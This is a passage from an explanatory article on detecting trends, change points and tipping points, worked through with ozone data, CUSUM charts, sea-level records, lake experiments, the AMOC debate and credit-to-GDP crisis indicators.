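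The best-known story of a missed warning sign is about the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground since 1957–58. Spring values at its stations had been falling since the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, but Joseph Farman and two colleagues did not publish the decline until May 1985. NASA had begun measuring Antarctic ozone by satellite in 1970 and launched two improved ultraviolet instruments in 1978. In the usual telling, NASA's software discarded the low values as errors, and nobody at the agency noticed the decline until Farman's paper appeared.

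That story is partly wrong. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who had often repeated it, corrected it on RealClimate. The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of overhead ozone) because it had no reference data for ozone that thin, but it did not delete them. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a first-hand account from NASA, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) write that the team spotted the problem within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days.

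Processing also ran about nine months late, so nobody examined the October 1983 data until mid-1984. The team had good reason to suspect a fault, because both ultraviolet instruments had deteriorated within a year of launch. They checked the readings against those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal ozone, about twice the satellite values. The station's reports were wrong because operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument.

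The British readings would have confirmed the satellite's low values, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his own low values. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed it on to the team that did. New South Pole data agreed with the satellite in October 1984. In December the satellite team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman published first.

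Farman was more critical in an interview quoted in a reader comment on Schmidt's article. He said that the software had flagged about 70% of that October's data and that nobody was looking. He complained that NASA would spend millions on a satellite but not pay one person to look at the data. But he agreed that the agency knew of the low values before his paper came out, and the December summary supports this. The satellite team seems to have noticed them late and to have had no quick way to check the readings.

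The scientists' models had also wrongly predicted that the damage would appear first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where ozone varies little naturally, and that total ozone would fall by only about 1% a decade. Measuring where natural variation is low is normally good practice, but here the models had the chemistry wrong. Raso and colleagues recommend keeping a few indicators beyond the necessary minimum, in case something happens that current hypotheses can't explain. The British record from Antarctica, begun long before anyone worried about the ozone layer, served that purpose.

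## Telling a change in the trend from noise

A salt reading of 46 in the town's well, just above the old range, could mean that sea water is coming in or only that the summer was dry. Statisticians split the problem into two tasks. One is to determine whether an existing record contains a trend. The other is to monitor new readings as they arrive and detect a change quickly.

### How many years a trend takes to show

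Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the years of monthly readings an analyst needs:

n = [(3.3 × σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- n is the length of the record in years.
- ω is the trend, in units per year.
- σ is the standard deviation of the monthly readings around the trend, which measures their usual scatter.
- φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's deviation from the trend and the next month's. At 0 the months are independent, and near 1 a high month almost always follows another high month.

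A real trend has to be 3.3 times the standard error of its estimate to have a 90% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. An analyst declares a trend when the estimate is more than 2 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in about 5% of records with no trend. One estimate in ten falls at least 1.3 standard errors short of the true trend, so the true trend has to exceed the 2-standard-error threshold by that much.

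Suppose σ is 2, ω is 0.1 a year and φ is 0.3. Then 3.3 × 2 / 0.1 is 66, the square-root term is 1.36, and their product is about 90. Raising 90 to the power 2/3 gives about 20 years. In that time the level rises by 2 units, which equals σ, the usual scatter of a single month.

Doubling the trend to 0.2 a year cuts the wait only to about 12.6 years. To halve the wait, the trend would have to be 2.8 times as large. Halving the noise shortens the wait exactly as much as doubling the trend, so choosing a measuring site with little noise can save years, provided the trend there is large enough. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that measure ultraviolet radiation. A trend of 5% a decade would take 17 years to detect at Tallahassee and 20 at Detroit. But past ozone losses imply trends of only 1.8% a decade at Tallahassee and 3.2% at Detroit, which would take 33 and 26 years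 to detect.

The estimated wait is uncertain, mostly because φ is hard to measure from a short record. For ozone at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but estimating φ from only two years of data would give a 95% range of 9 to 20 years. An unexplained jump halfway through the record, which a change of instrument can cause, adds about 50% to the wait.

Detecting a trend also takes longer with yearly readings. If readings are independent, taking one a year instead of twelve multiplies the wait by the cube root of 12, about 2.3. The well's readings have a σ of roughly 2.5, and the salt rises by 2 units a year, so the engineer would need about six years of September readings. This calculation doesn't use the engineer's knowledge that the level had been steady at 40 for years.

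### Noticing a change as it happens

When people know the normal level and the normal scatter, the simplest method is to raise an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. Quality engineers call this a Shewhart chart. It ignores earlier readings, so ten slightly high readings in a row don't raise an alarm.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. For each new reading, the analyst subtracts the normal mean and divides by σ to get a standardised reading, y. The running total C then changes by this rule:

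C(new) = the larger of 0 and C(old) + y − k

The alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k at every reading keeps ordinary scatter from building up in the total. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the size of the shift one wants to catch. A second total, with the sign of y reversed, detects falls.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The normal mean is 50 and σ is 5, but the true mean is about 56.5 from the eighth reading on.

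| Reading | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change, although no single reading came near the 3σ line at 65. But the total had been above zero since reading 2, so dating the change to the start of that run would put it six readings too early.

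The same chapter gives the average number of readings before an alarm for the two charts, each watching for both rises and falls:

| Size of shift | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many engineers run both.

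Raising the alarm limit, h, makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too little to see by eye. With h set to 2, the CUSUM detected the change 60 readings later, but with h set to 1, it gave a false alarm at reading 112. Detecting the change within 60 readings was lucky. A similar simulation in *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), which used a different method and alarm limit, took about 500.

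### The limit on speed, and why drift is different

No method can avoid the trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change. When false alarms are rare, the average delay can't be much shorter than the natural logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the information each reading carries about the change. This information measures how strongly a typical reading taken after the change supports "changed" over "unchanged". For normally distributed readings whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, it is d²/2.

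For a 1σ shift and one false alarm in 465 readings, the limit is 6.14 / 0.5, or about 12 readings. The CUSUM's actual delay of 10 readings is lower because the limit is approximate unless false alarms are extremely rare. Xie and colleagues report that a version of the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay if the analyst knows how the readings behave before and after the change. Often the analyst knows normal behaviour only roughly. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the limit to that case, where the delay depends on whichever version of normal behaviour is hardest to tell apart from the change.

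Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the logarithm in the formula. Detecting a 1σ shift then takes about five more readings, while detecting a 0.1σ shift takes about 460 more.

These figures all assume a sudden step, after which every reading carries the same amount of information about the change. When a drift begins gradually, the first readings carry almost none. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) shows that for changes that keep growing, the alarm can come, on average, only once the accumulated information reaches the total needed for a step.

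Suppose the salt in the well rose by only 0.5 units a year, a fifth of σ. The reading in year 10 would carry a hundred times as much information as the one in year 1, and the limit would be just under ten years. If every reading fell exactly on the trend, the CUSUM would stay at zero for two years and pass 5 in year 10, while a single reading would not reach the 3σ line until year 15. Doubling the drift would shorten the limit to about six years, because the limit is inversely proportional to the drift raised to the 2/3 power, as in the formula for establishing a trend.

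Exponential growth is easier to detect in one respect, which is that demanding fewer false alarms adds very little delay. In a new wave of infections, the example Liang and colleagues use, each day's count is further from normal than the last by a growing amount, so evidence of the change builds up very fast.

Methods that look for steps can also misjudge a drift. In a simulation in *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), they found the start of a gradual change late and then signaled its end while it was still going on. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) tests for the change of slope directly. It argues against subtracting each reading from the next, which would turn a steady drift into a step. In the slow version of the well, the yearly differences would shift by 0.5 units, but their scatter would be 3.5, because each contains the noise of two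 readings.

### An alarm or a probability

A CUSUM alarm means that its limit has been passed, but it doesn't give the council the probability that the salt is really rising. A Bayesian method does, if someone first states how likely a change is in any year. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the oldest version, by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. In their example, the probability that a change has happened stays near zero before the change and then climbs towards one, and the alarm sounds at 0.8.

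The update takes two steps. Say the council starts with a 10% probability that the salt has begun to rise, and believes there is a 2% chance of a rise starting in any year. Before the next reading, the probability goes up to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8%. If the new reading is four times as likely under a rise as under no rise, the probability becomes

(0.118 × 4) / (0.118 × 4 + 0.882) = 35%

Two more such readings raise the probability to 69% and then 90%. The council could order a pipeline design at 35% and start building at 90%, so it doesn't have to wait for a yes-or-no answer before acting.

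The drawback is that the result depends on the starting belief. A sceptical councillor who began at 1%, with a 0.2% chance of a rise starting each year, would arrive at 45% from the same three readings. Publishing the result under both starting beliefs shows how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

### Global sea level

Satellites have tracked the height of the world's oceans since 1993, and the rise is clear without statistical analysis. Sea level had risen 111 millimetres by the end of 2023, according to PreventionWeb's *The rate of global sea level rise doubled during the past three decades*. Columbia University's *Global Mean Sea Level Change*, a chart that combines tide gauge and satellite data, gives an average rate of 0.6 millimetres a year for 1900–1930, 1.4 for 1930–1992 and 3.63 for 1993–2025. Establishing that the rate was also rising within the satellite record took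 much longer.

*Consolidating Sea Level Acceleration* (Technical University of Denmark, 2020) compared measurements from two families of satellites over 1993–2018. Both showed the yearly rate of sea level rise increasing by 0.08 millimetres each year, with a stated error of 0.008. Over thirty years this adds 2.4 millimetres to the yearly rate, which matches PreventionWeb's figures of 2.1 millimetres a year in 1993 and 4.5 in 2023.

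The stated error is probably too small. Agreement between satellites makes a faulty instrument unlikely, but both satellite families measured the same ocean, with the same natural swings. *A Unified Framework for Trend Uncertainty Assessment in Climate Data Records* (2026) therefore combines measurement error with natural variability. Natural swings in ocean heat alone can shift a 25-year estimate by about 0.01. The estimate of 0.08 is still well above zero, so 2020 is a reasonable date for secure detection, about 27 years after the record began.

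Researchers still disagree about whether sea level rise sped up steadily or abruptly. *Abrupt trend change in global mean sea level and its components* (Leclercq, Oelsmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that two straight lines describe the record better than a steady acceleration. It estimates that sea level rose 2.9 millimetres a year in 1993–2011 and 4.1 in 2012–2024. One Bayesian method gave a 95% probability that the break fell between mid-2011 and the end of 2012, and another put it in September 2010.

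That 95% is easy to misread. Both methods build the trend from separate segments with breaks between them, so the figure is about when a break occurred, assuming that there was one. It isn't the probability that the sea rose in two straight lines and not along a smooth curve. To compare the two shapes, Leclercq and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter by 2 points. The lower score wins, and a gap of less than about 2 is usually too small to matter. The gaps depend heavily on how one treats the autocorrelation:

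| Treatment of the noise | Lead of two lines over steady acceleration | Lead of steady acceleration over one line |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly data, no autocorrelation | 72.3 | 251.5 |
| Monthly, each month depends on the last | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Monthly, each month depends on the last two | 4.5 | 24.8 |
| Yearly averages, each year depends on the last | 7.8 | 7.9 |

Steady acceleration scores better than a single straight line in every row, so the acceleration looks well supported. The sudden break is less certain. Leclercq and colleagues found its date by trying every possible month and keeping the best fit, but did not count the date as a parameter. Counting it would reduce each lead in the middle column by 2 points, turning the 1.3 lead into a deficit of 0.7.

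It matters to planners whether sea level rise is accelerating or constant. If the acceleration continues, sea level will rise another 169 millimetres over the next three decades, according to PreventionWeb. That is 46 millimetres more than the 123 that a constant 4.1 millimetres a year would add.

Leclercq and colleagues think natural variability is the most likely cause of the break, though they don't rule out a contribution from changes in human emissions. Sarah Connors of the European Space Agency (ESA), a co-author, says in ESA's *Global sea level rise is not steady* that the key question is whether the shift will last. Their paper came out about fourteen years after the break.

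Old instruments add uncertainty. The first years of the sea level record come from the TOPEX satellite altimeter, and any estimate of acceleration depends on calibrating it properly (Kleinherenbrink, Riva and Scharroo, 2019, *A revised acceleration rate from the altimetry-derived global mean sea level record*). Leclercq and colleagues found that using an earlier version of the data, with a different correction, lowers the 1993–2011 rate from 2.9 to 2.65 mm a year, which would make the later increase in the rate about a fifth larger.

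### Common errors

**Ignoring autocorrelation.** A run of high months can look like a trend. If φ is 0.5 and the analyst treats the months as independent, a test meant to give a false trend in 5% of records will give one in about 25%. It also makes planners too optimistic. In one case that Weatherhead and colleagues work out, the true wait is 23 years, but an analyst who ignored autocorrelation would expect 16. CUSUM charts have the same weakness, since the standard false alarm figures are for independent readings. (Rising autocorrelation can be a warning sign in itself, but here it is only a nuisance.)

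Choosing the start date after seeing the data can exaggerate or understate a change in the trend. Leclercq and colleagues give rates from two starting years because some of their data begin later. With a 1993 start, the rate of sea level rise from water added to the ocean increases from 1.2 to 1.9 millimetres a year around 2012. With a 2005 start, it increases from 1.6 to 1.9, less than half as much. For total sea level, the later start makes the increase look bigger, from 2.3 to 4.0 instead of from 2.9 to 4.1.

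Searching for the date of a change can also lead an analyst to mistake noise for a change. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) describes a test for a change of slope. If the slope hasn't changed, the test statistic at any one date chosen in advance follows a known distribution. The largest value across all dates will be higher by chance alone, so it needs a higher threshold. A CUSUM also searches for the most suspicious starting point, but its false alarm figures already account for the search.

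**Testing many series at once.** If 14 independent stations each have a 5% chance of showing a false trend, the chance that at least one does is 51%. Fourteen CUSUM charts that each give a false alarm once in 465 readings will together give about one every 33 readings. An analyst can keep the overall chance near 5% by testing each station at the 0.36% level instead of 5%. Detecting a real trend then takes about a sixth longer, which is a modest delay when the lead time allows it.

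**A trend can be real even when a test finds no significant change.** In the example that needed 20 years of data, an analyst who ran the test after 10 years would miss the real trend about four times in five. Leclercq and colleagues cite a surface warming rate of 0.18°C per decade for 2000–2009, a period that became known as a pause in global warming.

Reporting the range of trends that the data still allow is better. After 10 years, the example would typically give a trend of 0.1 a year, plus or minus 0.17. That range includes zero, but also 0.27, nearly three times the true rate. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) takes a related approach and tests whether a level has moved by more than an amount that matters in practice. For the well, the engineer could check each year whether the data rule out a rise fast enough to reach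 100 units before a pipeline could be ready. If they don't, a "not significant" result should not reassure the council.

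## Signs that a system is close to a tipping point

A trend test can detect a change only after it has begun. A lake can stay clear for years while phosphorus builds up in it. It turns murky once it passes a tipping point, the level of pressure beyond which its own feedbacks carry it into a different state. An engineer who recorded only the water's clarity might see no trend until the shift had begun.

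Since about 2004, researchers have looked for an earlier sign in the random fluctuations around the level, which count as noise in trend tests. A system close to tipping should recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called *critical slowing down*.

### How slowing down shows in the readings

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to a ball in a well. Weather and other small shocks keep knocking the ball away from the bottom, and feedbacks pull it back. The steeper the sides, the stronger the feedbacks. As pressure on the system rises, the well gets shallower and the ball takes longer to roll back. More of each shock's effect then remains at the next reading, so successive readings become more alike. New shocks also arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded,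 so the effects accumulate and the swings grow.

The simplest description of this is the first-order autoregressive model:

x(next) = φ × x(now) + shock

Here x is the distance from the normal level, and φ is the share of that distance still left at the next reading. It is also the autocorrelation between one reading and the next. The shocks are random, with standard deviation σ. If the swings are neither growing nor shrinking, their variance V must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives

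V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

| φ | Readings until half of a shock has faded | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3σ² |

The shocks are the same size in every row. Between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9 the variance roughly quadruples, so the typical swing doubles. At φ = 1 nothing pulls the system back after a shock.

Most of the change in these indicators comes late. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard equation for a system that tips when a pressure reaches a threshold. When the pressure is halfway to the threshold, the recovery rate is only a third lower than at the start, and the variance is about 1.5 times as large. At nine tenths of the way, the variance is 3.6 times as large. The indicators also came late in the lake fishery model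 of Biggs and her co-authors.

### How analysts look for it

Analysts usually begin by subtracting a smooth trend from the record to leave only the deviations. They calculate the variance and autocorrelation of the deviations within a window, often half the length of the record, and slide the window forward one reading at a time. Then they test whether the two measures rise, usually with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises.

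Each step can create a false signal or hide a real one. A trend line that is too stiff leaves part of the real movement in the deviations, where it looks like memory, while one that is too flexible removes the slow swings that carry the signal. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, so both measures drift smoothly up or down even in pure noise. A high tau therefore means little until it is compared with taus from simulated records that contain no slowing.

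Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) add in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that an analyst who tries many windows and filters will find false signals, as with any repeated test. The right window depends on how fast the system responds, which is often unknown.

The way people assemble the data can also create false warning signs. One widely used ocean dataset fills gaps with the average for 1971–2000. Most of the gaps are in the early years, so the early record looks steadier than it was, and variance and autocorrelation can both seem to rise later. Better satellite sensors reduce the noise, which lowers the variance and raises the autocorrelation. Dakos and colleagues suggest checking whether the two measures move in opposite directions, since real slowing should raise both. This check would detect the effect of a new sensor but not the effect of filled gaps.

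A single disturbance can also produce a false signal. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation of the years 1120–1270, which include the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly across 20% of the Earth's surface, and variance rose significantly across 24%. Once they accounted for neighbouring places having similar weather, neither result was significant.

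### Experiments on whole lakes, and a test on ordinary data

The best field evidence comes from lakes that researchers disturbed on purpose. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake full of small fish. The lake started with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass produced more than a thousand young. The small fish declined, larger kinds of animal plankton took over, and the amount of algae began to fluctuate. By August 2010 the lake resembled an undisturbed neighbouring lake where bass already dominated.

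Floating sensors measured chlorophyll in the lake's algae every five minutes. The variance of the chlorophyll readings was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and at times their autocorrelation was close to one. These signs appeared after the shift had begun but more than a year before it was complete. Carpenter and colleagues call the conditions ideal, because they changed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a second lake for comparison.

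A later team, led by Michael Pace, tested whether such a warning could be used in time, which the earlier work had not done. The team gradually added nutrients to one lake and stopped when the readings passed limits it had set in advance. The University of Virginia reported that the algae then quickly declined, while a large bloom formed in another lake that the team kept enriching. Pace says in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

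Two weeks' warning was enough because the team could stop adding nutrients at once. It would be no use against phosphorus that leaks from farmland for decades. Pace himself thought it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

The signs can appear across space as well as over time. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that spatial variance and autocorrelation changed before an algal bloom that researchers had induced by adding nutrients. They found no such changes in a lake without added nutrients.

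Ordinary monitoring data have given much weaker results. In 2023, researchers tested the signs on long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Mendota. They treated the plant and animal plankton in each lake as separate communities, and judged that only four of the 18 had gone through a true tipping point. Several others had changed abruptly in some other way, and in those cases the theory gave no reason to expect slowing.

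The researchers then checked how often each method could tell the tipping records from the rest, where guessing would score 50%. The usual sliding window, applied to one kind of plankton at a time, scored 29% on yearly data. The best method, which combined many kinds of plankton and used a window that grew as new readings arrived, scored 71% on yearly data (95% range 47% to 87%) and 59% on monthly data. These scores may be too high, because the researchers chose the filtering that worked best for each method.

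This doesn't contradict the experiments, because Carpenter's team had readings every five minutes and knew what was disturbing the lake. The monitoring records had a median length of 17 years and at best one value a month, and most managers have data like these.

Published results are more favorable. Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 studies that applied early warning signs to real data, and 67.8% reported success while 3.4% reported failure. They advise caution, since many of the studies examined collapses already known to have happened, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings.

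### Why the signs can fail

The theory was developed for *bifurcation tipping*, in which slowly rising pressure flattens the well until it disappears. In *noise-induced tipping*, random shocks push the ball out while the well is still deep. This can happen without the system slowing down first, so there is usually no warning.

In *rate-induced tipping*, conditions change too fast for a system to follow its shifting equilibrium, though the same change might have done no harm if it had happened slowly. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, consider this important for ecosystems because the climate is probably changing too fast for many of them to keep up. Researchers disagree about whether early warning signs can help here. Rietkerk and colleagues say they cannot, and Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading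 Transitions*, explain that the mathematics behind the signs applies only to small deviations from an equilibrium, which the system has already left behind. Dakos and colleagues think a warning is possible, but it would be unwise to count on one.

Gradual pressure and random shocks usually act together to tip a system. As the pressure builds, smaller shocks become enough to tip the system, so it often tips before the pressure reaches its threshold. Even a correct warning therefore can't show exactly when the system will tip.

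Slowing can also occur with no tipping point ahead. Rietkerk and colleagues gradually increased the flow of fresh water in a simple model of the Atlantic's circulation. The circulation collapsed when the feedback was strong, but declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both cases.

Changes in noise can also cause false alarms. In the autoregressive model, doubling σ while φ stays at 0.5 raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.33, slightly more than real slowing to φ = 0.9 would. The autocorrelation would stay at 0.5 and show that the alarm was false, unless the shocks had also begun to last longer. The Amazon has had three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005, and Dakos and colleagues note that such events clearly alter the signals there.

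The analyst may also be measuring the wrong thing. A complex system loses stability mainly in one direction, as a table with one loose leg wobbles only one way. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) shows that a measurement that barely reflects that direction can miss the slowing, and that some measurements even show the opposite signal. The paper proposes a way to construct a better measurement from the data, which worked in a global ocean model. But its datasets typically had about 10,000 points, which few real records can match.

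Clarke and colleagues found that in their simple model the signs work only if the system responds at least ten times faster than the pressure changes. They took 50 years as the timescale of climate change and compared it with earlier estimates of response times for several parts of the Earth system. The Amazon rainforest takes 50 to 200 years to respond and the Greenland ice sheet at least 1,000, so both are far too slow. Comparing many places at one moment relaxes the requirement about tenfold, but only where distant places behave fairly independently, so it may help with forests but is less likely to help with an ocean current whose parts move together.

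### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Enough fresh water in the North Atlantic could shut it down. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) looked for slowing and also estimated when the collapse would come. *Timing the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) outlines the method, which assumes that the pressure on the circulation moves towards its critical value at a constant rate.

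Press coverage quoted in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gave a range of 2025 to 2095 for the collapse, with 2050 as the central estimate. In their preprint, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) had put the collapse at around 2057 and written that about 150 years of indirect records only "marginally fulfilled" the conditions for an early warning. The 2025–2095 range predates *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, in which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) published new code after finding two errors in the file for the AMOC estimates.

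Ben-Yami, Morr, Bathiany and Boers replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times from historical data. A rough calculation shows how much a small error in the recovery rate can change the predicted date. Near this kind of tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls steadily if the pressure rises steadily. Suppose the rate fell from 1.0 to 0.8 over a century. Its square fell from 1 to 0.64, and at that pace it would reach zero, the point of collapse, in another 178 years. If the final rate was really 0.7, the collapse would be 96 years away, and if it was 0.9, 426 years. The calculation also assumes that the square keeps falling steadily, which depends on future emissions, and that the indirect records track the circulation.

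The AMOC also responds slowly. Clarke and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 15 to 300 years for its response time, but their condition would require 5 years or less. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years' warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Moored instruments have measured the real circulation only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline takes 29 to 67 years of data from these instruments, so they could detect one in 2033 at the earliest.

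Some researchers use warning signs based on a system's physics. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the AMOC collapse in a complex climate model by adding fresh water. Before the collapse, the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carried across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum, which could serve as a warning. The usual statistical signs in the same simulation depended on which years they analysed. They concluded from reconstructions of today's ocean that the AMOC is on its way to tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues object that nobody yet knows how often the physical signal would appear without a collapse.

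Newer studies still disagree about whether the AMOC is close to a tipping point. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warnings. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated an AMOC collapse. A few decades before it, the simulated Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years. Satellites show the real Gulf Stream drifting north since 1993, which they take as indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening now. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that any weakening has occurred so far. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the main climate models in the latest IPCC assessment shows an abrupt collapse this century,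 although the IPCC no longer has high confidence in that finding.

A planner shouldn't rely on any of the published dates. The lack of a clear warning isn't reassuring either, because a record this short is very unlikely to show one.

### From a signal to a probability

A burglary will very probably set off a car alarm, but most car alarms don't mean a burglary, because passing trucks and thunder set them off too. Rietkerk and colleagues use this comparison to explain a common mistake. Slowing is likely if a tipping point is near, but that doesn't make a tipping point likely whenever someone finds slowing. They propose the same Bayesian rule that the town council could use for its well:

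odds after the signal = odds before × (likelihood of the signal if tipping is near ÷ likelihood if it is not)

A simple Atlantic model provides an example. Suppose the records show a rising trend with a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the simulations, a trend of exactly that size was about five times as likely without an approaching tipping point as with one, which gives a likelihood ratio for tipping of 0.191. Suppose also that experts had thought "no tipping" twice as likely as "tipping", so the initial odds of tipping were 0.5. The new odds are 0.5 × 0.191 = 0.0955, which is a probability of 8.7%.

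In this example, the trend lowered the probability of tipping from 33% to under 9%, though someone who misread the significance test might have announced a 95% chance. With a ratio of 5 instead of 0.191, the trend would have raised the probability to 71%. Rietkerk and colleagues stress that the numbers are made up and are not evidence about the real Atlantic.

Estimating the probability that a system is close to a tipping point requires inputs that are hard to find. Experts disagree about the starting odds, and an analyst who overlooks an innocent explanation for the signal will get a probability that is too high. Many studies compare their signal only with random noise, which leaves out smooth transitions, changing instruments and volcanoes. An explicit calculation still has the advantage that critics can see each assumption and change it.

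### Quantities that simply keep growing

All these signs apply only to a system that stays close to an equilibrium and returns to it after a shock. A quantity that keeps growing has no equilibrium, so there is no recovery to slow down. The first step of the procedure, subtracting the trend, would remove the growth, which is the part that matters.

The signs can even mislead. The quantity that doubles every four months grows from 12.5% to 100% of its danger threshold in a year. If its readings always scatter by 5% of the current level, the scatter grows eightfold and the variance 64-fold, even though there is no tipping point. The autocorrelation might not change, even as the quantity passes the threshold. For a quantity like this, people need to know its growth rate and how far it is from the threshold.

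## Testing an indicator and setting its alarm level

The well in the coastal town has never turned undrinkable, so the council can't check how often a salt alarm would have been right. Banking supervisors have more evidence. Many countries have had banking crises, often after years of rapid lending, and economists have records of the lending and the crises. Supervisors can use these records to count how many past crises an indicator would have warned of and how often it would have raised a false alarm.

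### Hits and false alarms

Economists usually do this with the *signals approach*, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed for sudden collapses in the value of a country's money. An alarm counts as correct if a crisis follows within a set period, the *crisis window*. Kaminsky and her co-authors used a window of 24 months. Each month in the record then belongs in one of four cells:

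| | Crisis within the window | No crisis within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| No alarm | C (miss) | D (correctly quiet) |

The *hit rate* is A / (A + C), and the *false alarm rate* is B / (B + D). The *noise-to-signal ratio* is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. It is 0 for a perfect indicator and 1 for a useless one, which sounds as often in quiet times as before crises.

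The ratio alone is a poor guide to setting the alarm level, because a very high level can produce almost no false alarms while missing most crises. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann therefore looked for the lowest ratio among alarm levels that caught at least two thirds of crises. They work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

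### The credit-to-GDP gap

The BIS's best-known indicator is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, which is total credit to households and non-financial companies, as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-term trend of that percentage. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 points. A large gap means that borrowing has outpaced the economy for some time. Subtracting the trend accounts for the gradual growth of credit as a financial system develops.

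The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter. For a credit ratio c and a trend μ, the filter chooses the trend values that minimise

Σ (cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ [(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises bends in the trend. A larger λ gives a straighter trend. Economists set λ to 1,600 for ordinary business cycles in quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and the standard conversion multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio (4⁴ = 256), which gives roughly 400,000. The BIS method calculates the trend for each quarter using only data up to that quarter, because a supervisor at the time would have had no later data.

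Aldasoro and colleagues tested the gap on 30 crises with a three-year window. At an alarm level of 9 points, it caught 80% of them with a noise-to-signal ratio of 25.7%, so the false alarm rate was about 20%.

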